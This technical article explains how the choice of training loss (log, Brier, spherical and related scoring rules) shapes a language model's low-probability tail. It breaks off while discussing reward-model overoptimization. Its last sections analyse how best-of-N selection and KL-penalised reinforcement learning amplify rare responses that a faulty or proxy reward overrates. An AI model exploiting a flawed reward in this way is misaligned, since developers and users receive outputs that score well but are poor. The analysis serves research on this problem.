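# How the Choice of Training Loss Shapes a Generative Model's Tail Behavior on Unfamiliar Inputs

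## Scoring rules as training losses

A generative language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and writes by picking continuations according to those estimates. It learns them from a large body of existing text, the training corpus. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the text that actually followed, computes the size of the error, called the training loss, and adjusts the model to reduce it. For nearly all language models, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed text. Statisticians have long known of other losses that are also lowest, on average, when the probabilities are accurate. The choice of loss affects how much probability a model gives to continuations that are rare, odd or wrong, particularly where the corpus offered little to learn from.

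### How a language model assigns probability

Language models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. In principle a model could store a probability for every whole text. In practice this is infeasible, as *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) notes, and models instead produce a distribution over the next token, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole sequence then follows by multiplication, a factorization that *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally:

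$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The model generates text by sampling one token, appending it to the earlier ones and repeating the calculation.

The neural network's last layer outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, which can have any size and either sign. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

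$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A softmax's outputs are all positive and sum to 1, as *EMTeC* (2024), a study of how people read machine-generated text, notes. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so a softmax can make a token improbable but cannot rule it out. Across a large vocabulary, these small probabilities add up. If one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a logit 15 higher than each of the others, each of the others has a probability of about three in ten million, and together they hold 1.5% of the probability. If the gap shrinks to 10, they hold 69%.

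The tail is the large set of continuations to which a model gives very low probability. After "The capital of Australia is", the tail contains gibberish, false statements, and correct continuations that few people would write. Probability alone does not distinguish among these.

An unfamiliar input is one that is unlike the training data or rare in it, such as a question about an obscure village or a half-written proof with a mistake that appears nowhere in the corpus. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the main phase of training evaluates the model's predictions after token histories from the corpus, not after text the model itself has generated. The loss therefore has no term for a context that the corpus lacks, and the model's probabilities there are a by-product of what it learned elsewhere.

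### Scoring a prediction

The theory behind training losses developed largely around weather forecasting. A scoring rule is a function $S(p,i)$ that scores a predicted distribution $p$ once the outcome $i$ is known. If higher scores are better, the negative of the score is a loss.

Let $q$ be the true distribution of outcomes. The expected score of a prediction $p$ is its average score over outcomes $i$, weighted by their true probabilities: $S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,S(p,i)$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution, so that $S(q,q)\ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$. The rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches that maximum. Under an improper rule, another prediction can have a better expected score than $q$, and training then drives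 the model toward that prediction.

Four rules matter for what follows.

| Rule | Score when outcome $i$ occurs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $\ln p_i$ | strictly proper |
| Brier | $2p_i-\sum_j p_j^2$ | strictly proper |
| Spherical | $p_i\big/\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$ | strictly proper |
| Linear | $p_i$ | improper |

The log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log likelihood in machine learning, is $-\ln p_i$. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, written as a list with a 1 for what happened and 0 everywhere else. This equals 1 minus the expression in the table. Published versions differ by constants, and for yes-or-no questions often by a factor of two. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, attributes these differences to tradition, since a proper score remains proper when it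 is shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. The spherical score divides the probability of the observed outcome by the Euclidean length of the probability vector.

The linear score is the probability a model gave to the outcome that occurred, and overconfidence can raise its expected value. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner, 2019) gives an example with two outcomes, whose true probabilities we can take to be 1/3 and 2/3. A model that reports exactly these has an expected score of $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac59$. A model that reports 0 and 1 has a higher expected score, $\tfrac23$. The expected scores of three reports under all four rules are as follows.

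| Rule | Truth (1/3, 2/3) | Even (1/2, 1/2) | Certain (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.637 | −0.693 | −∞ |
| Brier | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Spherical | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.667 |
| Linear | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

Only the linear score rates a falsely certain report highest. It does the same with more outcomes, where the highest-scoring report gives all the probability to the most frequent outcome, even if its lead is small.

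The shortfall of a prediction against the truth is its excess loss, the expected loss of the prediction minus the expected loss of the true distribution. For the log loss the excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log ratio between the two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

With natural logarithms, the log score's excess is measured in nats. In the example, the even report has an excess of 0.693 − 0.637, or about 0.057 nats. For the Brier score, the excess is the squared distance $\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$. Both quantities are zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so both rules are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every bounded, strictly convex function of a probability vector generates a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many others.

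Unlike propriety, which describes scoring rules, calibration describes predictions, which are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster announces. Calibration is a weaker requirement than correctness. Haghtalab and colleagues count the even report in the example as calibrated, because the outcomes to which it gives probability 1/2 have an average probability of 1/2. But the report omits the fact that one outcome is twice as likely as the other, and all three strictly proper rules give it a worse score than the true distribution.

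### Why proper and local together mean logarithmic

A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The log and linear scores are local, but the Brier and spherical scores are not, because both contain a sum over all possible outcomes.

McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, illustrates the difference with a coin toss that is followed by a die roll only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters both give heads a probability of 0.7 but disagree about the chance of a six. When the coin lands heads, the log score gives them the same score, while the Brier score ranks one above the other because of their different probabilities for a six, even though the die was never rolled. McCutcheon takes this as a reason to insist on locality. Gneiting and Raftery call the general principle debatable, noting that atmospheric scientists have wanted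 scores to give credit for probability placed near the actual outcome.

Whatever one thinks of locality as an ideal, it narrows the field to one. With three or more possible outcomes, a rule that is both proper and local must have the form

$$S(p,i)=A\ln p_i+B(i)$$

where $A$ is a constant, positive if the rule is strictly proper, and $B(i)$ does not depend on the prediction and so has no effect on training. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version of this in 1966, and Bernardo another in 1979.

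Suppose the score is a smooth function $f(p_i)$ of the probability assigned to the observed outcome alone, and let $q$ be the true distribution. At the best prediction, shifting a small amount of probability from one outcome to another must not improve the expected score, so $q_i f'(p_i)=q_j f'(p_j)$ for every pair of outcomes. Propriety requires the true distribution to be a best prediction, so $q_i f'(q_i)=q_j f'(q_j)$. With three or more outcomes, $q_i$ and $q_j$ can vary independently, so $x f'(x)$ must be the same constant for all $x$. Therefore $f$ is a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant. McCutcheon shows that the smoothness assumption is unnecessary.

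The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes, so it applies to a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. It fails with two outcomes because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. Even the Brier score can then be written in terms of the observed outcome's probability alone.

### Whole sequences and single tokens

Locality became decisive for language models because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ sequences of just 20 tokens. Computing the Brier score of a prediction over whole sequences would require squaring and adding the probabilities of all of them. The log score requires only the probability of the observed sequence, which is the product of 20 token probabilities. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the main reason the log loss became the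 default, since no other strictly proper rule could be computed for whole sequences.

The logarithm has a further convenience. It turns products into sums, so that

$$-\ln p(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Scoring the whole text and scoring each token separately give the same number.

Shao and colleagues observed that scoring each token separately also lets the other rules in. At any one position the outcome is a single token, and the softmax has already computed the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The sum of their squares costs little extra. The training loss for any rule $S$ is then

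$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\,x_t\big)$$

and the proof that this keeps the right optimum takes two steps. For a strictly proper $S$, the expected score at each position is highest only if the model's next-token distribution equals the true one for that context. If every next-token distribution is right, their product is the true distribution over whole texts. The average runs over contexts that occur in real text, so the guarantee covers those contexts and no others.

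For rules other than the logarithm, scoring token by token is different from scoring the whole sequence, even though both have the same optimum. In an example from McCutcheon, one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, another says 1/3 and 4/5, and both treat the cities as independent. It rains in both. Adding up the squared errors city by city gives a loss of 0.500 for the first forecaster and 0.484 for the second, so the second wins. Applying the Brier score to the four joint outcomes gives 0.750 for the first and 0.844 for the second, so the first wins. Under the log loss, the second wins either way, because it gave rain in both cities a probability of 4/15, while the first gave it 1/4.

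The Brier score can also be estimated for short runs of tokens without summing over every possible run. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) does this to evaluate models on runs of one to four tokens, using the fact that $\sum_j p_j^2$ is the probability that two independent samples from the model match. The estimator draws two samples, adds 1 for each that matches the observed text, and subtracts 1 if they match each other. On average, the result equals the Brier score. On long passages, the samples would almost never match the observed text or each other, so the estimate would nearly always be zero.

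### When the choice of rule matters

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same optimum, the true distribution. The Brier, spherical and log losses would therefore all produce the same model if it had unlimited data, could represent that distribution, and was trained all the way to the optimum. The choice of loss matters only when the optimum is not reached or not known.

Language models normally fall short of the true distribution, because the corpus is finite, training stops early, and a softmax can approach a probability of zero but never reach it. The problem is worse on unfamiliar inputs, where the corpus may contain only one continuation of a given context, or none, and so provide no reliable estimate of the true distribution. The scoring rule partly determines which errors remain, because different rules penalize the same misplaced probability differently.

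The differences between scoring rules can be hard to see in averages. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, a Brier-based measure closely tracked the log loss across conventional models and training checkpoints, with a correlation of −0.966 (negative because one rises as the other falls). But ordinary continuations dominate an average over ordinary text, so this comparison barely tests the tail. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used five strictly proper rules in turn to reward a language model's stated forecasts of news events. The resulting forecasters differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale.

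There are four approaches to handling the tail. The first is to keep the log loss; its supporters argue that a model should assign some probability to anything that might turn out to be true. The second is to use a different loss, so that training puts less emphasis on improbable outcomes. Some developers prefer a third approach, which leaves training unchanged and cuts off improbable tokens when the model generates text. The fourth is to build models that leave some probability unassigned when their uncertainty is high, instead of spreading all of it over possible answers.

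## What each rule charges for misplaced tail probability

Suppose a model gives a 0.01% chance to an event whose true chance is 1%. A second model gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is 0.01%, and a third gives the first event zero probability. Their excess losses are as follows.

| Rule | True 1%, model 0.01% | True 0.01%, model 1% | True 1%, model 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.036 | 0.0095 | infinite |
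| Brier | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Spherical | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The log loss penalizes understating the rare event's probability nearly four times as much as overstating it by the same factor. The other two rules penalize both errors almost equally, and they penalize a probability of zero barely more than a probability of 0.01%.

A short approximation explains the pattern. Let $q$ be the true chance of a rare event, $p$ the model's estimate, and $r=p/q$. When both chances are small, the excess log loss is close to

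$$q\,(r-1-\ln r)$$

and the excess Brier loss is $2q^2(r-1)^2$. As $r$ approaches zero, the logarithm grows without limit, though slowly. For a 1% event, each further tenfold understatement adds about 0.023 nats. The Brier charge for understatement can never exceed $2q^2$.

The two expressions also shrink at different rates as events get rarer. If the true probability falls from 1% to one in a million, the log loss from understating it a hundredfold falls by the same factor of 10,000, while the Brier loss falls by a factor of 100 million. Getting any single rare continuation right therefore reduces the Brier loss very little during training.

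### Why the log loss weights small probabilities

For events that either happen or don't, every proper rule is a weighted mixture of simple decisions, a construction that *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses to build a family of rules. Imagine people who each take a precaution if the chance of an event exceeds some personal threshold $c$. A forecast of $p$ when the truth is $q$ misleads only the people whose thresholds lie between the two, and it costs each of them an amount proportional to $|q-c|$. Adding up these costs, with a weight $w(c)$ on each threshold, gives the excess loss:

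$$\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)}|q-c|\,w(c)\,dc$$

The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log loss weights each threshold $c$ by $w(c)=1/(c(1-c))$, which becomes very large near 0 and 1. Under the log loss, the thresholds between 0.01% and 1% together get about as much weight as those between 1% and 50%, compared with about one fiftieth as much under the Brier score.

The formula also explains the asymmetry in the table. The smallest thresholds carry the most weight. When the true probability is 1%, $|q-c|$ is large at those thresholds, but when it is 0.01%, $|q-c|$ is small there and offsets the large weight.

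For a small error, the excess loss is about half the squared error times the rule's weight at the true probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a study of forecasting tournaments, uses this to compare the rules: Brier penalizes small errors uniformly, the log score penalizes them harshly near 0 and 1, and the spherical score penalizes them most in the middle. Under the log score, a small error of a given size adds about 25 times as much loss when the true probability is 1% as when it is 50%. The ratio is 1 under Brier and about a third under the spherical score.

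### Probability spread over junk

The log loss depends only on the probability a model gives the observed token, not on how the model distributes the rest. People sometimes say this makes the log loss unusual in tolerating junk. To test that claim, suppose only one token can be correct and a model gives it 95% probability. The other 5% is either all on one wrong token or spread evenly over 50,000 wrong tokens.

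| Rule | 5% on one wrong token | 5% over 50,000 wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Brier | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Spherical | 0.0014 | 0.00000003 |

The log loss gives the same penalty however the model distributes the misplaced 5%. When the 5% is spread over 50,000 wrong outcomes instead of placed on one, the Brier score's penalty halves and the spherical score's falls by a factor of about 50,000. The spherical score is the most lenient toward the thin spread because it depends on the angle between the predicted and true probability vectors, which 50,000 tiny components barely change.

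Each rule's units are a matter of convention, so the tenfold gap between the log loss and Brier in a column of the table doesn't mean that the log loss is ten times stricter. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) rescales each rule so that certainty in the right answer earns 1 and an even spread over all answers earns 0. On that scale, with 50,001 tokens, the penalty for putting 5% on one wrong token is 0.0047 under the log loss and 0.0050 under Brier, which makes the log loss look slightly more lenient. Rescaling preserves only the ratios between penalties under the same rule.

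The common claim is partly right, because the log loss penalizes junk less than Brier does, relative to the penalty for missing something real. Under the log loss, the penalty for putting 5% of the probability on thinly spread junk is 1.4 times the penalty for understating a 1% event a hundredfold. The ratio is about 13 under Brier and less than a thousandth under the spherical score. If the model gives a real event zero probability, the log loss is infinite, and junk is only that bad if it leaves the right token with no probability.

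The charge also depends on how open the context is. Suppose the truth is a distribution $q$ over good tokens, and the model moves a share $\varepsilon$ of its probability from them, in proportion, to $N$ junk tokens. The excess log loss is $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ whatever $q$ looks like. The excess Brier loss is

$$\varepsilon^2\Big(\sum_j q_j^2+\frac1N\Big)$$

The sum is 1 when only one token is right and 0.01 when 100 tokens are equally good, so the penalty for the same 5% of thin junk is about a hundredth as large in the second case. Brier training therefore does much less to remove junk where many continuations are acceptable than where only one is, while the log loss penalizes it equally in both cases.

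The reverse error, ignoring a real but thin tail, came up when Shao and colleagues combined their token-level losses with label smoothing, which trains a model toward a deliberately blurred target. In their worked example, the target puts 90.1% on one of 100 labels and 0.1% on each of the others. A model that puts all its probability on the main label has an expected log score of minus infinity, against −0.778 for the target itself. Its Brier score is 0.802, against the target's 0.812, and its spherical score is 0.9010, against 0.9011. They observed that under some rules training could fail to reproduce the smoothing, because the loss was nearly flat around the optimum. To address this, they added a logarithmic term for any label whose probability had fallen below its smoothed target.

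### What the gradients do

Excess loss measures how bad a finished prediction is. Training depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. The algorithm moves the logits against the gradient, so the gradient's size determines how much one example raises or lowers a token's logit.

Let $y$ be the observed token, and let $\delta_{iy}$ be 1 if $i=y$ and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the softmax gives

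$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial z_i}=p_y(\delta_{iy}-p_i)$$

The derivative of $-\ln p_y$ with respect to $p_y$ is $-1/p_y$. Multiplying this by the derivative of $p_y$ with respect to logit $i$, which is $p_y(\delta_{iy}-p_i)$, cancels $p_y$ and leaves $p_i-\delta_{iy}$, the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The same steps give the following gradients for the other losses, where $C=\sum_j p_j^2$.

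| Loss | Gradient on logit $z_i$ |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $p_i-\delta_{iy}$ |
| Linear | $p_y\,(p_i-\delta_{iy})$ |
| Brier | $2p_i\,(p_i-\delta_{iy}+p_y-C)$ |
| Spherical | $\dfrac{p_y}{\sqrt C}\Big(\dfrac{p_i^2}{C}-\delta_{iy}\Big)$ |

For the observed token, the gradient of every rule except the logarithmic one contains $p_y$ as a factor. If the model gives that token a probability near zero, it learns almost nothing from the example. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021), a textbook, describes the same effect for a single artificial neuron with a yes-or-no output. With squared error, the gradient contains the slope of the output function, which is close to zero when the output is confidently wrong. With cross-entropy, the slope cancels and the gradient is proportional to the error.

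Two numerical examples illustrate this. In the first, the observed token has a probability of 0.0001, one wrong token has 0.9, and the rest is spread thinly across the other tokens. In the second, which appeared earlier, the observed token has 0.95 and each of 50,000 junk tokens has one in a million.

| Loss | Push up on an observed token at 0.0001 | Push down on one junk token at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
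| Logarithmic | 0.9999 | 0.000001 |
| Linear | 0.0001 | 0.00000095 |
| Brier | 0.00036 | 0.000000095 |
| Spherical | 0.00011 | 0.000000000001 |

Rescaling a loss does not remove the difference in the first column. When an observed token has probability 0.0001, the gradient on its logit is about twice as large as at probability 0.5 under the log loss, but only about 1/2,500 as large under the linear loss.

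The second column shows that the log loss shares a weakness with the other rules. Its gradient on a token that did not appear equals that token's probability, so the gradient shrinks as the token becomes less likely. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes a further complication caused by rounding. Once the observed token leads by a large enough margin, standard software returns a loss of exactly zero and no gradient on the observed token, though the tiny gradients on the other tokens remain.

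Suppose the same token always follows a given context, and training can adjust each logit independently. Let $E$ be the total probability on 50,000 equally likely junk tokens. Under the log loss, $E$ shrinks at a rate of about $E^2$, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before. Under Brier, the rate is about $2E^3$, so each tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as long as the one before. These rates don't predict training time in real networks, where contexts share parameters and optimizers rescale gradients, but they do suggest that switching to Brier would not, by itself, remove thinly spread junk probability from the tail faster.

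The rules differ more in how they treat tokens that did appear. Whether the loss should push strongly on these tokens depends on why the model gave them low probability. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between valid knowledge that the model has not yet learned and faulty examples that conflict with what it has already learned. The log loss applies the same large push to both.

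### Families of rules between the extremes

The log, Brier and spherical scores belong to two larger families, both of which Shao and colleagues describe. Each has a parameter $\alpha$ greater than 1. The power score is

$$S(p,i)=\alpha p_i^{\alpha-1}-(\alpha-1)\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

and the pseudo-spherical score is

$$S(p,i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha-1}}{\Big(\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}\Big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}}$$

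At $\alpha=2$, the power and pseudospherical families give the Brier and spherical scores, respectively. If we subtract 1 from each score and divide by $\alpha-1$, both families approach the log score as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Every member is strictly proper, and those with $\alpha>1$ give a finite penalty when an outcome assigned zero probability occurs.

The parameter $\alpha$ therefore controls how strongly the loss pushes on rare tokens. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the push on an observed token with a small probability $p$ is roughly proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$. At $p=0.0001$, that factor is 0.0001 for $\alpha=2$ and 0.01 for $\alpha=1.5$, and it rises to 1 as $\alpha$ approaches 1. A developer who finds the log loss too sensitive to stray tokens can choose a value between 1 and 2 and still have a rule whose optimum is the true distribution.

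A simpler family drops the sum over the vocabulary. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, and Wang and colleagues both study the loss

$$\frac{1-p^a}{a}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the observed token. They use it for supervised fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on example responses. The log loss is the limit as $a$ approaches 0, and $a=1$ gives the linear loss. The push on the observed token is $p^a(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=a/(1+a)$. For the log loss the push is strongest near zero. With $a=1$ the peak is at one half, and with $a=10$ at about 0.91, so training mostly reinforces tokens that the model already favored.

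This family is local, and by the theorem in the previous section only its logarithmic limit can be proper. To find what the others reward, maximize $\sum_i q_i p_i^a$ over all probability vectors $p$. For $a$ between 0 and 1 this function is concave, so the maximum lies where a small transfer of probability between any two tokens brings no gain. That requires $q_i p_i^{a-1}$ to be the same for every token, and hence

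$$p_i\propto q_i^{1/(1-a)}$$

Take three tokens with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and set $a=0.5$. The exponent is 2, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum of 0.46 gives 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. The rarest token has lost more than three quarters of its probability. Other values of $a$ give these optima:

| $a$ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
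| 0 (log loss) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 0.289 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00000002 |
| 1 or more | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When $a \ge 1$, the function is no longer strictly concave, and its maximum puts all the probability on the most likely token. When $a < 1$, the optimum is the true model's distribution with its logits divided by $1-a$, which practitioners call lowering the temperature. This suppresses rare tokens according to their frequency alone, so it reduces the probability of a correct but unusual continuation by the same factor as that of a typing error that is equally common in the corpus.

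With $a=0.5$, the true distribution in the example has an expected loss of 0.679, higher than the sharpened distribution's 0.644. This contradicts a theorem in Wang and colleagues' paper, which states that the expected loss in this family is lowest when the prediction equals the truth.

The power score is proper because its sum penalizes excessive concentration. Without the sum, the score is $\alpha p_i^{\alpha-1}$, which rewards the same predictions as the local loss with $a=\alpha-1$. For instance, the linear loss is the Brier loss without its $\sum_j p_j^2$ term, up to constants. Omitting the sum saves little computation, so anyone who chooses the local loss must want the sharpening.

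### How statisticians have chosen among the rules

Theorists have written much more about which rules are proper than about which proper rule to use. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) calls the literature on the second question "very sparse". Three papers in that literature bear directly on the tail, and their conclusions differ.

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, favored the Brier score. He proved that it is the only score, up to scale and an added constant, with four desirable properties. The most relevant here is neutrality, which requires the penalty for predicting $p$ when the truth is $q$ to equal the penalty for predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. The first table of this section tests neutrality. The log loss clearly fails, and the spherical score fails by about 1%, too little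 to see in rounded figures. Selten also objected that the log score is unbounded and reacts strongly to small changes in a prediction.

Neutrality is attractive for comparing two scientific theories when there is no reason to favor either. It is less obviously right when the two errors have different consequences. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that the Brier penalty reaches its maximum of 1 (in a version of the score for two outcomes) when a system gives the true class zero probability. Its example is a system that occasionally reports a zero chance of a tumor in a patient who has one. Such a system should probably not be in use, but because the penalty is capped, averaging can hide the problem.

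Bickel favored the log score partly because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the right answer. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. On a question with four options, a student who gives the right answer 60% and one wrong answer 40% has the same Brier score as a student who gives the right answer 51% and divides the rest evenly. Bickel examined five years of Stanford University exams in which 1,030 students assigned probabilities to the answers. Over a whole exam, the three rules ranked students almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.99, but the differences on single questions could be large. If Brier had replaced the log score, a tenth of the class would have dropped at least 21% in rank on one question, and on another, nearly a third of the students would have scored lower than someone who gave the right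 answer less probability.

His other argument concerns risk aversion. People who dislike uncertain rewards report probabilities that are more even than their actual beliefs, and the log score caused the least distortion of this kind in most of the cases he computed. A language model trained to minimize average loss has no attitude to risk, so this argument has little bearing on it. The exam result is more relevant. Whole-exam totals, like the averages over ordinary text in the previous section, hid large differences between individual predictions, and those differences come from how the leftover probability is distributed.

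Machete (2013), in *Contrasting probabilistic scoring rules*, compared scoring rules by which errors each penalizes less, without naming a best rule. Suppose the true chances of two outcomes are 90% and 10%. One forecaster says 95% and 5%, and another says 85% and 15%, so their errors are equal and opposite. The excess log loss is 0.021 for the first and 0.011 for the second. The excess Brier loss is 0.005 for both, and the excess spherical loss is 0.0015 for the first and 0.0019 for the second. Machete proved that whenever two forecasts of a two-outcome event have equal and opposite errors, the log score ranks the more uncertain one higher, the spherical score ranks the more confident one higher, and the Brier score ranks them equally. The log score result fits a criticism that *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024)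 repeats from earlier work, that minimizing the log score can produce forecasts that are too spread out.

We can extend the example to the size of a vocabulary by dividing the 10% evenly among 50,000 tokens. If the two forecasters also spread their tails evenly, their log losses do not change, and the Brier score still penalizes them equally. The spherical score still favors the smaller tail, but the penalties are now about 0.00000003 and 0.00000004, a difference so small that it could hardly affect training.

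Machete treats choosing a rule as deciding which departures from the truth one prefers. He recommends the log score for seasonal forecasts of drought in Britain, because water companies that underestimate the risk may fail to restrict use in time. For forecasts of extreme inflation he recommends the spherical score, because exaggerating the risk could set off panic buying. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) similarly describes a proper rule as an opinion about which distinctions between probabilities are important. A language model's tail resembles both of Machete's cases at once, since it mixes rare truths with junk, and a rule based only on probabilities has to penalize them alike.

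## How later optimization enlarges small probabilities

A base model is trained only to predict its training corpus, and few people use one directly. Developers first adjust it, or select among its outputs, to get responses that score well on some measure of quality. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Both adjustment and selection can make a response common even if the base model almost never writes it.

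### Selecting the best of many samples

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose the base model writes a certain response with probability $p$, and the reward model ranks that response above all others. The program misses it only if all N samples miss it, so it returns the response with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

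At $p=0.001$, a single sample produces the response 0.1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. A response 100 times rarer needs about 100 times as many samples to reach 63%.

Later optimization can make a rare response more likely if it scores well, even if it isn't good. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The best one has a true quality of 0.9 and a base probability of 16%. The rarest has a true quality of 0.1 and a base probability of 0.5%, but a faulty reward ranks it first. Wahi's figures imply the following results.

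| N | Chance of returning the rarest output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.10 |

Selection helps at first because the reward ranks the three most common outputs correctly. Beyond eight samples, the two rarest outputs, which the reward overrates, begin to dominate the selections. Wahi also tries a reward that overrates the most common output. Quality then falls from the start, and a smaller tail would not help.

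### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The algorithm samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. If reward were the only goal, the optimum would be a model that always gave the highest-scoring response. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model $\pi_0$, and train the new model $\pi$ to maximize

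$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$ and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The KL divergence here averages over the new model's own responses, whereas the excess log loss averages over real text.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain. This requires $r(y)-\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ to be the same for every response, and hence

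$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose a response has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and its reward exceeds that of every other response by $\Delta$. The optimal model multiplies the response's odds, initially 1 to 9,999, by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. The odds become even when $\Delta=\beta\ln 9{,}999$, or about $9.2\beta$.

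In practice that lead can be tiny. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models with $\beta=0.005$ and rewards measured in standard deviations. With those settings, a lead of 0.046 standard deviations would give the 1-in-10,000 response half the probability at the optimum.

Actual training stops well short of the optimum, and it can directly reinforce only the responses it samples. Each of these runs had 600 steps with 512 samples per step, or about 307,000 samples. If every sample had a one-in-a-million chance of showing some behavior, a run would produce it 0.3 times on average. Training can still reach rare behavior in stages, by first reinforcing more common responses that resemble it.

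### How much protection a smaller probability gives

Under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, making a response 100 times rarer adds $\beta \ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$, to the reward lead it needs to reach even odds. A one-in-a-million response needs a lead of about $13.8\beta$, compared with $9.2\beta$ for a one-in-ten-thousand response. Because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of rarity, a training loss that shrinks the tail gives limited protection against later optimization.

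The local loss $(1-p^a)/a$ from the previous section is an example. With $a=0.5$, its optimum squares the odds between any two tokens. If a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 competes with one dominant alternative, its probability falls to 1 in 100 million, and the lead it needs doubles to $18.4\beta$. If the developer then halves $\beta$, the lead returns to its original size.

The protection adds up over a response. If a response contains ten unusual tokens and the new loss makes each of them 100 times rarer, the response's log-probability falls by 46 nats. Changing the loss could therefore protect much more against text that is odd throughout than against a response that depends on one unlikely choice. For example, an opening word that commits the model to answering a question it should decline may be followed by ordinary prose.

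Later optimization cannot enlarge a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero and best-of-N selection never samples the response. But a softmax never outputs zero, so a zero has to come from some other mechanism. A zero would also stop later optimization from finding a rare response that happened to be correct. Defenders of the log loss therefore stress coverage, the extent to which a model gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them.

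### What happens when the reward is imperfect

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this problem. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of these. They then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the larger reward model's score, which they treated as true quality, rose and then fell.

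For best-of-N selection, the gain in true quality followed the curve

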